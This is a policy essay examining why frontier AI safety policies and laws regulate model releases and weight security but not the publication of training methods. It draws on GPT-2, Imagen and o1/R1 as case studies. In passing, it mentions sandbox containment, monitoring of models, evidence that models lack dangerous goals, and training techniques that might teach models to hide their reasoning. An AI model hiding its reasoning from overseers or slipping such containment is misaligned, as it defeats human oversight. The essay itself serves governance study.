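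In October 2024 Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 security in more detail, in a non-binding list that is still on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). The list again includes restricting staff access to training techniques and hyperparameters, with several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role. The stated purpose is now to limit the damage from an attack and "reduce insider risk", with no mention of proliferation.

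In version 3.4, the most explicit passage about training methods concerns redactions. It allows Anthropic to remove technical details of its models and "training methodologies" from its public risk reports to protect intellectual property. Anthropic may also redact information for public safety if someone could exploit it to cause harm. A training method could qualify on that ground too, but Anthropic lists methods under intellectual property.

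A company that keeps a technique secret because it is valuable property can choose to give it away. But if the technique is secret because it would help dangerous developers, publishing it defeats the purpose of the secrecy, no matter who publishes it.

Anthropic may well guard its training methods more closely than it did in 2023, although its published safety reason for doing so has weakened. Its policy still commits it to maintaining the ASL-3 protections or better. Version 3.4 also guarantees access to the full, unredacted risk report to at least 200 people, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, because some information is sensitive enough to need tighter compartments.

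### Promises that depend on being ahead

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot follow the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

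Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, which it can do in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress is running, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

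A footnote shows how Anthropic counts a doubling in the rate of progress. If computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of that growth happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't show whether the company has reached this point. The estimate is based on well-specified tasks, and its baseline is a year in which AI was already helping. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly, and the policy also requires that automated research plausibly explain the doubling.

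In one of the two situations, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

This means a developer could end its own duty to delay by publishing a method that makes a rival more capable, a possibility the policy does not mention. Suppose A had adopted the same terms and had a highly capable unreleased model at 3e26, while B was stuck at 2e26. A would have to delay. If A then published its method, B could train at 6e26, A would no longer have a lead, and its duty to delay would end.

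No company is likely to do this on purpose, since it would give up the lead that makes the delay bearable. More realistically, a lead can shrink gradually through papers that research staff publish for ordinary reasons, even if nobody intends to affect the promise.

In the other situation, competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. A published method could help more developers build highly capable models, including some developers with weak safeguards. Then it would no longer be true that "all" such competitors can make strong safety arguments, and the duty to delay would not apply.

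A similar difficulty arises with marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other models already pose the same risks. Anthropic defines it relative to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic's own paper had helped a competitor build such a system, one could reasonably object that the risk was avoidable. The policy requires the company to compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, but not to say how the competitors got their capabilities. When marginal risk is a major part of the case for going ahead, the policy requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

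OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than simply citing competition, but they too apply regardless of how the other developer gained its capability.

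### What counts as a deployment at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model might cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds. At "High", a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At "Critical", a model could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

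The rules apply to deployments that might cross a threshold. Examples include a new frontier model for customers, a significant agent for internal use only, an unexpectedly capable distilled model, and a change such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model or releasing its weights. All of these involve putting a system into use or changing who can use it, while a paper about how to build a system does neither.

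The framework is strictest about Critical models, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company could obey this rule while its researchers published the technique that had brought the model to that level. In the worst case, a competitor would use the published account to continue developing a capability that the company had judged too dangerous to develop further.

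In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that new monitoring was adding about 20% to the company's computing costs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* lists stronger monitoring throughout development, earlier safeguards for alignment and security, and tougher requirements for scaling up the later stages of training. Many research workloads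 related to Astra or cybersecurity stayed on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard.

These measures concern how OpenAI trains and monitors its models. The outline of the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has the same focus. It divides safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment. "Research" here means containing models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) while staff work on them.

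In May 2026, OpenAI also issued a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. The document describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

### Theft and voluntary disclosure

Security rules normally prevent theft but leave the owner free to give away what they protect. The companies have added a second rule for weights to address this gap.

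In 2023, Anthropic promised to protect the weights of ASL-3 models against theft, and to release them only if experts had first tried to misuse the model in the form to be released and found no practically important route to catastrophe. It added that this test might be difficult or impossible to pass, since users can remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded. OpenAI also protects weights and treats releasing them as a change that may call for new safety reports.

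Methods are protected only against theft, not against publication. Copying A's training recipe from its servers would be a security failure, but A's own researchers could publish the same recipe in a conference paper as part of their ordinary work. B would probably prefer the paper, which is legal to use and includes an explanation and test results. A paper also reaches every developer, whereas a thief might pass the recipe to only one buyer.

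It is reasonable to trust a method's owner more than a thief, because a company can read a paper before publishing it and leave out the sensitive parts, which are what a thief would look for. Most methods are also harmless to share. These reasons support letting the owner decide after some kind of review, but the policies don't require one.

Many of the texts protect only weights. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property for purposes of cybersecurity and insider threats. Anthropic repeated that promise in its first scaling policy, and the Seoul commitments include similar language. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized" modification or transfer, which does not include anything a company chooses to publish itself.

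OpenAI's security rules are broader. For High-capability models, OpenAI limits access to systems and data by job function and need to know, which should cover the code and documents that describe a training method. It also promises protection against insiders. These controls would prohibit an employee from leaking the method, but not from publishing it with the company's permission.

The most demanding security rules apply to models that reach the threshold for automated research. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights at roughly "SL4", a level defined in a RAND report on securing weights. SL4 security can probably thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. A higher level, SL5, means withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic also plans ambitious research projects to protect its own systems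 against the world's best-resourced attackers, and wants to log and analyse all critical activity in its AI development.

How much this protection helps depends on who wants the model. An attacker without a large computing cluster needs the weights because it can't train the model itself, but a state or company with enough chips may need only the training methods. If a developer guards its weights at SL4 but publishes those methods, such a state or company may still be able to reproduce the model.

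### How far transparency duties reach

The law mostly does not require developers to reveal their methods. They must inform the public about risks, tests and safeguards, but can generally withhold trade secrets.

Under its own rules, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months on its models' capabilities, the dangers they might pose and the safeguards in place. It must disclose each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. When a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer gets a version with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights.

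The reviewers then comment publicly on the redactions, including whether they strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. They also assess the report's reasoning, say where they disagree with its main claims and recommend ways to reduce risk. They are not allowed to reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic's questions to them about disclosure are whether the report contains enough information and whether the redactions are justified. Anthropic does not ask them whether it has published too much, in the report or anywhere else.

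OpenAI promises to publish the results of its capability tests for major deployments and its reasons for going ahead, including any decisive "context about a model's development". It would presumably have to mention a new training technique if the decision depended on it, but it can redact or summarise where necessary "to protect intellectual property or safety".

Similarly, SB 53's transparency reports cover items such as the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and risk summaries. Large developers must also say how far outside evaluators took part, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks of internal use. None of these items is a training method. A developer may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as those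 same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

After its final amendments, New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's law. Like that law, it lets developers leave trade secrets out of the safety documents they publish.

The EU asks for far more information about methods, but mostly in private. Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act require providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the training process, "including training methodologies and techniques", and the key design choices and the reasons for them. Providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, and Article 78 obliges officials to protect trade secrets. Signatories of the code of practice whose models pose systemic risk also send the AI Office a report on each model, with a high-level description of how they trained it.

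Providers must also tell companies that build products on their models what the models can do and how to integrate them, though the Act again makes allowance for trade secrets. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training, mainly to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest. A competitor might learn something from the summary about the mix of sources, but not how the developer filtered or ordered them.

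One rule in the EU AI Act rewards openness. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and information on its use, is exempt from the documentation duties towards regulators and product builders. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training uses more than 1e25 operations. This excludes frontier models, so the incentive affects smaller developers, whose architectures are less likely to be new.

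So a developer could keep its methods private for safety reasons without violating any of these transparency duties, and it could not claim that transparency law had forced it to publish them. An embedded evaluator or a regulator can learn how a company trained a model without the information reaching its competitors.

### Export rules and published technology

The main American export controls contain a very broad exemption for published knowledge, although their purpose is to stop useful technology from reaching certain countries, with or without the owner's consent. Amodei and others rely on export controls to keep advanced chips out of China.

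The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover goods, software and technology, which includes the information needed to develop or produce a controlled item. But under section 734.7, unclassified technology stops being subject to the regulations once it is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website, presenting it at a conference that the interested public can attend, or placing it in a public library is enough.

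The exemption also lets an author send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers before publication, if the author intends to make it public on acceptance. Section 734.8 adds a similar exemption for fundamental research whose results the researchers are free to publish and intend to share broadly.

This creates a sharper version of the asymmetry in the company policies. If a training method counted as controlled technology, A might need a licence to explain it privately to an engineer in China, but not to post it publicly where every engineer in China could read it. Publishing the method takes the information out of the regulations altogether.

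The US government followed the same principle when it briefly tried to control model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of some models trained with more than 1e26 operations to its control list, but it exempted weights the developer had already published. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the wider rule that included this control.

Some encryption software stays under the regulations even after publication, unless its publisher meets certain conditions, and classified information is never exempt. A government could in principle treat some AI methods the same way, though it would have to define them, and scientists would object strongly.

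Anthropic names export controls as a reason it might redact a risk report. That is prudent for information it is not sure it may release, but the regulations would rarely prevent a company from publishing its own unclassified training method. This gap matters for the competition in chips, because a method that triples efficiency gives a developer as much effective compute as tripling its chips. The United States can refuse to export the chips, but these rules do not stop anyone from publishing the method.

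### Oversight, or a result of the purpose

The simplest explanation for the missing clause is that scaling policies are commitments about hazard, and a paper contains no model to test.

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if there is a plausible path to severe harm and the company can measure how near a model is to enabling it. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A published method fits the last criterion because nobody can withdraw it, but its contribution to harm is hard to measure. OpenAI can test whether its own model helps a novice make a known pathogen, but it has no comparable test for what another company's future model will do when trained with a better optimizer.

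The purpose of the documents explains the omission for biological weapons and cyberattacks. It explains it less easily for automated research, because there the companies are concerned about pace, while the rest of their policies deal with hazards. Anthropic worries that automated research alone could speed up capabilities until all the other threats develop very quickly. OpenAI fears that new capabilities and risks could emerge faster than it can identify them through oversight.

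Neither company's safeguards cover the publication of methods. At this threshold Anthropic recommends protection against theft and misuse, controls on insiders, and evidence that the models have no dangerous goals. OpenAI requires its High security standard at the lower threshold and a halt to development at the upper one. Suppose an AI system at either company discovered a method that doubled the efficiency of training. These rules would clearly cover using it in the next model. Publishing it would speed up AI research at every other company, which is the outcome both documents describe as dangerous, so the omission is hard to defend on the policies' own terms.

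Anthropic is also unlikely to have overlooked publication. Six months before its first scaling policy, it wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because doing so could speed up progress. The policy counted algorithmic improvements as scaling and linked the spread of training techniques to the spread of dangerous models. The company most likely regarded publication as a matter of research practice and kept it out of the policy, but no version of the policy explains why.

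The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research on models before they reach the market. According to a recital, the law should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research. EU lawmakers deliberately left research largely unregulated, but they did so to protect science in general. The exemption is not evidence that they considered a frontier company publishing its best training method.

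Anthropic could begin to fill the gap without amending its policy. Under version 3.4, a risk report covers the risks of the company's "models and actions" and must include any other considerations material to the analysis. Publishing a powerful training method is an action, so a risk report could discuss its likely effect on other developers' capabilities. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, has authority to interpret it. But the officer's listed duties are to approve decisions on developing and deploying models and to review major contracts, so the company could publish a paper without the officer reviewing it.

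## Whether the reasons for withholding a model apply to its methods

A developer that holds back a model for safety reasons but publishes the recipe for it breaks none of the policies or pledges described so far. It may still be acting against its own reasons. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. The commitment exists to avoid speeding up other developers.
2. Publishing a method can speed them up.
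3. The effect can be as large as that of releasing a model.
4. Nothing peculiar to publication outweighs the effect.

If all four hold, the commitment should cover methods too. Publishing a paper would still not breach a promise about launches, whatever the promise's purpose, but the company should either extend the promise or explain why the reason behind it applies only to models.

### Pace, hazard and the purpose of a promise

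The premise about purpose clearly holds for Anthropic's 2023 statement about not publishing capabilities research. In the same essay, the company said it wanted to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". Research can accelerate deployment through a paper as well as through a product.

The promise that Moskovitz and Gwern remember applies less clearly to methods. It was meant to avoid feeding a race. A launch does that partly by giving competitors a motive, since they lose customers and their investors get nervous, whereas a paper gives them the means to compete. A company that worried only about provoking competitors could therefore publish methods without contradicting itself. But it would be odd to worry only about that, since much of the danger in a race comes from its speed.

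A commitment about hazard usually has a different purpose. Suppose a company keeps a model private because it could help a novice make a known pathogen. A paper on a better optimizer doesn't help the novice, who has no computing cluster to train a frontier model. The company can therefore leave methods out of its commitment without being inconsistent. That omission is harder to defend if the training method is cheap enough for the novice to use, or if the dangerous ability is automated AI research.

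In both historical cases in which a developer published the method and withheld the model, GPT-2 and Imagen, the developer was concerned about the harm the model might cause. These cases show what outsiders can do with a paper, but they can't show that anyone broke a promise about the pace of AI development.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in *Better language models and their implications*, whose authors included Dario Amodei. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller model. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use GPT-2 for misleading news, impersonation and spam. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped to limit how many would do so at first.

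OpenAI also wrote in the post that the innovations behind GPT-2 were so central to AI research that nobody could control research in these areas without slowing AI as a whole. A company worried about spam would see that slowdown as a drawback of secrecy, while a company worried about the pace of AI development would see it as the reason for secrecy.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had never worked with this kind of model before, had a version of the full-size model in under four months. Writing as ConnorJL in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros, not counting the computing time that Google donated. He had to guess at details missing from OpenAI's paper, such as how the size of the training steps changed over the run. In an *Addendum*, he conceded that his model performed significantly worse than the original. He had planned to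 release it on 1 July but changed his mind after talking to researchers.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had publicly released a full-size model. Later that month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released one. Their paper, *OpenGPT-2*, reported that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done much of the work. The group valued the cloud computing at about $50,000, and its model scored similarly to OpenAI's on most test datasets. OpenAI released its own full model in November.

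The paper was only one of the things that helped the Brown group, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that a paper speeds others up. OpenAI called GPT-2 a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and data, so much of the method was already public. The Brown group adapted code from Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and kept most of its settings. They also used the text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models. The paper mainly added the finding that the method worked surprisingly well at ten times the scale. Other groups would probably have found that out on their own, though nobody can say when.

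By August Nvidia had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of OpenAI's. This got less attention, but it is more relevant to the frontier. Like developer B in the hypothetical example, Nvidia had more hardware than the inventor and used it to scale the design up further. Withholding the weights didn't prevent this, because Nvidia didn't need them.

The publication also undercut OpenAI's own purpose, at least partly. By November, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, accepted that "security through obscurity" would no longer work, since OpenAI had described the model and motivated people could replicate it. But they also found that the people who discussed misusing GPT-2 on public forums understood little about machine learning. Those people could have used a finished model but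 probably could not have trained one. Solaiman and colleagues thought the staged release had mainly affected people of low and middling skill, which is roughly the effect a commitment about hazard is meant to have.

### Imagen

Google's Imagen turns a written description into a picture. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, which Google's researchers published in May 2022, explains how. A language model called T5, already trained and left unchanged, converts the description into numbers. A second model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a small image remains, and two more models enlarge the image.

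The paper gives the size of each model, the number of training steps, the number of chips and the make-up of the training data. It also reports which choices mattered. For instance, enlarging the language model improved the pictures much more than enlarging the model that generates them. Competitors could otherwise have spent a lot of computing time finding that out.

Google withheld the model, the code and a public demonstration because its researchers were worried about harassment, misinformation and social bias, including a tendency to generate people with lighter skin. They wanted to advance research on image generation, encouraged others to try even larger language models, and weren't worried about the pace of progress. Publishing the method was consistent with their reasons for withholding the model, as long as nobody could easily use the paper to recreate it.

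Imagen's method was easy to turn into code, but producing a trained model from that code was harder. An independent programmer opened a public repository for an Imagen implementation on 23 May 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms. A copy of the repository from April 2024 still offers no trained weights, and the programmer describes the remaining work as finding the computing power and the data.

A better-funded group, backed by Stability AI, released DeepFloyd IF in April 2023, eleven months after the Imagen paper. The model follows the paper's design, as Willison (2023) noted at the time in *IF by DeepFloyd Lab*. It uses the same language model in the same way, and it also generates a small image and then enlarges it twice. Its largest image-generating model has 4.3 billion parameters, against Imagen's 2 billion. Stability AI reported a score of 6.66 on a standard measure of image quality, compared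 with Imagen's 7.27, where lower is better. It offered the weights of the first two stages for download under a research licence.

The resemblance makes this the clearest example of a capability spreading through a paper. The gap in scores is weaker evidence, since Google's researchers had warned that the measure doesn't fully match what people see. Imagen also combined ideas that were already public, so someone might have built a similar system without the paper.

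The harms that Google feared had arrived sooner through Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. According to ActuIA, it went to researchers on 10 August 2022 and to the public on 22 August. Its developers were extending their own earlier work. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits "insights" from Imagen among several other sources, and CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* traces one design choice to Imagen, the use of an already trained text encoder without changes. Stability AI's chief executive put the training cost at $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. The developers would very likely have released a similar model without Google's paper, though perhaps a slightly worse one.

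Imagen is evidence that a paper can give others a capability, but because image generators were never at the frontier of general AI, it is not evidence that doing so advances that frontier.

### o1 and R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, letting outsiders use the model without telling them how to make it. It disclosed that it had trained the model's step-by-step reasoning with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It did not disclose the algorithm or the training problems. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

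Ten weeks later, on 20 November, the Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with downloadable weights and a paper on the method.

The paper describes an experiment with a variant called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a model that had only been pretrained, gave it problems with checkable answers, and had it write a group of attempts at each. Simple rules scored every attempt for a correct answer and the right format. Training then made the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely. The model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, though DeepSeek had shown it no worked examples of reasoning. R1 itself, which DeepSeek first trained on a few thousand worked examples, scored about as well as o1. DeepSeek later put the cost of the reasoning training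 at about $294,000, in addition to about $6 million for the underlying model.

So secrecy about the method didn't hold DeepSeek back for long, though the reason is less clear. DeepSeek was already working in this direction, having published the idea of scoring each attempt against its group's average in February 2024, seven months before o1. It may have concluded from o1's launch that the direction deserved a large investment. In January 2025 OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, though the hidden reasoning would have been hard to copy that way. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar recipe in the same week as the R1 paper. This looks more like several groups arriving at similar methods, encouraged by o1, than like one group copying another.

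The R1 paper is an example of publishing a method, and its effect is easier to see among small groups than at the frontier. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the R1-Zero effect in a small model that plays a number game, for about $30 of computing. OpenAI and Google already had reasoning models. The paper's effect at the frontier depends on whether they also knew how little the recipe needed, which outsiders have argued about and can't settle.

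### How large the effect is

The three cases allow a crude comparison to test the premise that publishing a method can matter as much as releasing a model.

| Case | What outsiders had | What they lacked | Time to a comparable outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Paper, small model | Full weights, data, training code | Under four months for a weaker copy, six for a good one |
| Imagen | Detailed paper | Weights, code | Eleven months |
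| o1 | Use of the model, a rough description | Method, raw reasoning | Ten weeks for a preview, four months for R1 |

For GPT-2 and Imagen, the wait is roughly how much sooner outsiders would have had such a model if the developer had released the weights with the paper. For o1, it is the most time a paper could have saved them. Even a complete recipe published on launch day could not have brought DeepSeek's preview forward by more than ten weeks, or R1 by more than about four months, though it might have made both models better.

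On these numbers, withholding the model delayed outsiders at least as long as withholding the method did. The comparison is unfair, because it sets two students and a small image laboratory against one of the most capable developers in China, and downloadable weights against paid access. It also measures only how long others took to catch up. A rival with more computing power than the inventor, as Nvidia had, can use the paper to surpass the inventor, and then publishing the method can matter more than releasing the model. The cases show that this can happen, but not that it usually does.

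A publication can fall under a commitment about pace even if it speeds up AI development less than a release would, as long as the speedup is large enough that the commitment already treats it as worth avoiding. A company that thinks a six-week training delay is worthwhile, as Anthropic does, has a reason to hold back a paper that might save competitors ten weeks. The argument therefore needs only the weaker premise that the effect can be large enough to matter, which is fairly secure.

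### "They would find it anyway"

The history of o1 supports this objection, since two Chinese companies described much the same recipe within days of each other. The history of GPT-2 does too. According to Packt Hub, the machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar complained at the time that OpenAI was presenting its model as if nobody had done such work before, when other groups were researching the same thing.

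Rediscovering a withheld method takes time, and time is all that any commitment about pace can gain. The objection that others will get there anyway applies equally to models, since if one developer doesn't release a model of a certain level, another will before long. Anyone who supports delaying training or release by a few months therefore can't dismiss a similar delay gained by withholding a paper.

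The objection succeeds where competitors already have the method, but the publisher rarely knows whether they do. Solaiman and colleagues admit that before announcing GPT-2 they were unsure whether and how quickly other laboratories would develop similar systems, and that afterwards they mostly couldn't find out how far replication attempts had got. A publisher can wrongly assume either that competitors have a method or that they lack it, as the Chinchilla scaling laws and the reports about o1 suggest.

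A developer may also find the objection too convenient. If every developer publishes a method because the others will soon discover it anyway, they all learn it sooner than any of them would have alone.

### A release teaches competitors too

If a company sells access to a model, its competitors will see what the model can do, guess how it does it, and perhaps train on its answers. A promise to keep the method secret might then protect very little. What OpenAI revealed when it launched o1 may have been most of what DeepSeek needed.

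A commitment to withhold both the model and the method avoids the problem. For a company that does release its models, the argument for withholding methods is more limited. Competitors inevitably learn something from a release, but publishing a paper is optional. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning after the launch, which suggests it thought there was still something to protect. A paper can also spare competitors failed attempts that they would still have to make after a release. Google's Imagen paper, for example, reported which parts of the model were worth enlarging.

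The objection does affect how useful a publication clause is. The clause may delay a capable competitor that is already close behind by weeks. It could delay everyone else for longer, because they are less able to work out the methods from a finished product.

### Commercial secrecy

Frontier companies already keep their best methods secret because the methods are commercially valuable, so a promise not to publish them can look empty.

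Companies publish valuable methods when they benefit from it. Google published the details of Imagen while OpenAI was competing with it in image generation. DeepSeek published R1's method when it was trying to catch up. A company in that position may gain users and recruits from openness, or may want to make the leader's secret less valuable. Nvidia sells chips, so it profits when more developers can train large models. Researchers also want to publish, and a company that never lets them may find it harder to hire.

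Where commercial secrecy already prevents publication, a company gives up almost nothing by promising to withhold its methods. The promise begins to matter when the company's interest changes, for instance after it falls behind or when a method stops giving it an advantage, because only the promise then prevents publication.

A less direct argument is that secrecy speeds up progress. Companies invest in research partly because they can keep the results to themselves, so if everyone had to publish, methods would be worth less and investors might fund fewer of them. This may be true, but a developer would need some evidence of the size of this effect before relying on it, since publishing a paper also speeds up progress directly, and does so much sooner.

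### Concentration and scrutiny

The hardest objection to answer is that withholding methods leaves knowledge, and the power that comes with it, in a few companies. The programmer who reimplemented Imagen said the last thing people need is for this technology to be in the hands of "an elite few". Solaiman and colleagues defended restricted access but also worried about fairness to researchers who can't afford large amounts of computing.

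Withholding also makes scrutiny harder. Anandkumar complained that OpenAI had thwarted reproducibility with GPT-2, and other scientists can't check a result they can't repeat. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so releasing one would help people trying to detect it. Google's researchers said they withheld Imagen partly because outsiders had audited LAION-400M, a public dataset the researchers had used, and had found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in it. If the dataset had been private, Google might have known less about the risks of its model.

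A partial reply is that most scrutiny requires access to a model but not to the methods used to train it. During the staged release of GPT-2, OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the unreleased versions. Researchers at Cornell could then test whether people believed the model's news articles, without being able to train GPT-2 themselves. In one group, 72% found the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

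However, this kind of access leaves the developer in charge. OpenAI chose the partners, and its standard agreement required them to submit every manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds. This rule was more explicit about publication than anything in the company's later framework for itself. Some questions also require knowledge of the method. A researcher who wants to know whether a training technique teaches models to hide their reasoning has to know what the technique rewards. An embedded evaluator or a regulator could investigate that in confidence, but there are few of them, and thousands of scientists will notice things they miss.

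The objection about power is even more difficult. Publishing a method doesn't necessarily make developers more equal, since those with the most computing power can usually do the most with it. But publication does at least give the method to small laboratories, and to universities and countries that would otherwise depend on what a few companies choose to sell.

If only careful developers withhold their methods, they can use the methods that careless developers publish without sharing their own. Someone worried about the pace of AI development might welcome that. But it works only if the companies that consider themselves careful are right, and every frontier company says it takes safety seriously.

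How far these considerations outweigh the acceleration depends on the method. They are strong for a technique that makes models easier to monitor, because it benefits everyone and may do little for capabilities. They are weaker for an optimizer that cuts every large developer's computing bill by a third, because outsiders can scrutinise the resulting models without it. So the objection is a good reason to make exceptions, but it doesn't justify excluding all methods from a commitment about pace.

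Automated AI research would strengthen both the case for publishing methods and the case for withholding them. If AI systems come to do most of the research, a private method could help one company build a lead that nobody can close, and a published one could speed up every company. Delaying publication would partly address both concerns. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's full weights for nine months before releasing them, and a developer could do the same with a training method.

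## How a publication clause could be written

A developer that wants to delay or withhold its training methods for safety reasons has few texts to copy. OpenAI published one sentence on the subject in 2018. Two smaller organisations have published policies, journalists have described the rules at Google DeepMind, and one group has drafted an international agreement that would ban some papers. None of these could be used unchanged, but each answers a question that the others leave open.

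### Five rules, from a forecast to a ban

In its Charter, OpenAI commits to "providing public goods", which in 2018 included publishing most of its AI research. It also predicts that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing safety, policy and standards research will become more important. This is a forecast rather than a commitment to publish less, and the only commitment in the passage favours publishing. OpenAI does not specify which kinds of research it will withhold or who will decide.

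The forecast came true. OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 in 2023 than it had about GPT-2 in 2019. By 2023 it also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and the sentence is too vague for readers to tell which reasons prevailed. OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026, as Index.vn reports, but the Charter was still on its website that June.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI, adopted a publication rule in November 2018. Soares (2018), its executive director, announced that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. This reversed the normal practice, in which a research group publishes a paper unless someone objects.

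The rule covered most of MIRI's work because Soares thought nobody could reliably identify the dangerous part in advance. In his view, a theory of how to align AI could resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, makes computations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to share. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but modern machine learning grew out of it. Finding out which one the theory resembled might take years, so Soares wanted caution and possibly very long delays.

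Soares also had reasons unrelated to danger. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely when they could have an idea first and worry about its safety later, and they would spend less time explaining half-finished work. He also expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more difficulty recruiting and raising money. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about its consequences.

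MIRI's experience with secrecy provides little data. By its own account, MIRI concentrated on these research directions from 2017 to 2020, spent several years reconsidering, and then made policy and communications its main work. Outsiders can hardly judge whether the secrecy prevented any harm, because they would need to see the results MIRI kept private.

The most detailed policy is the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, a London company led by Connor Leahy. The company uses "infohazard" to mean information that speeds up the arrival of human-level AI. Its examples include code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. They also include the fact that Conjecture uses, or is interested in, a faster technique that someone else has already published, because disclosing this could draw attention to the technique.

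Conjecture classifies every project as secret (open to named people), private (open to named groups) or public. A new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Leahy, as coordinator, knows all the secrets and needs a good reason to refuse a request for secrecy. Before a private project becomes public, all its members must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Each secret or private project has a list of the people or groups who know about it. The company reviews the policy every quarter.

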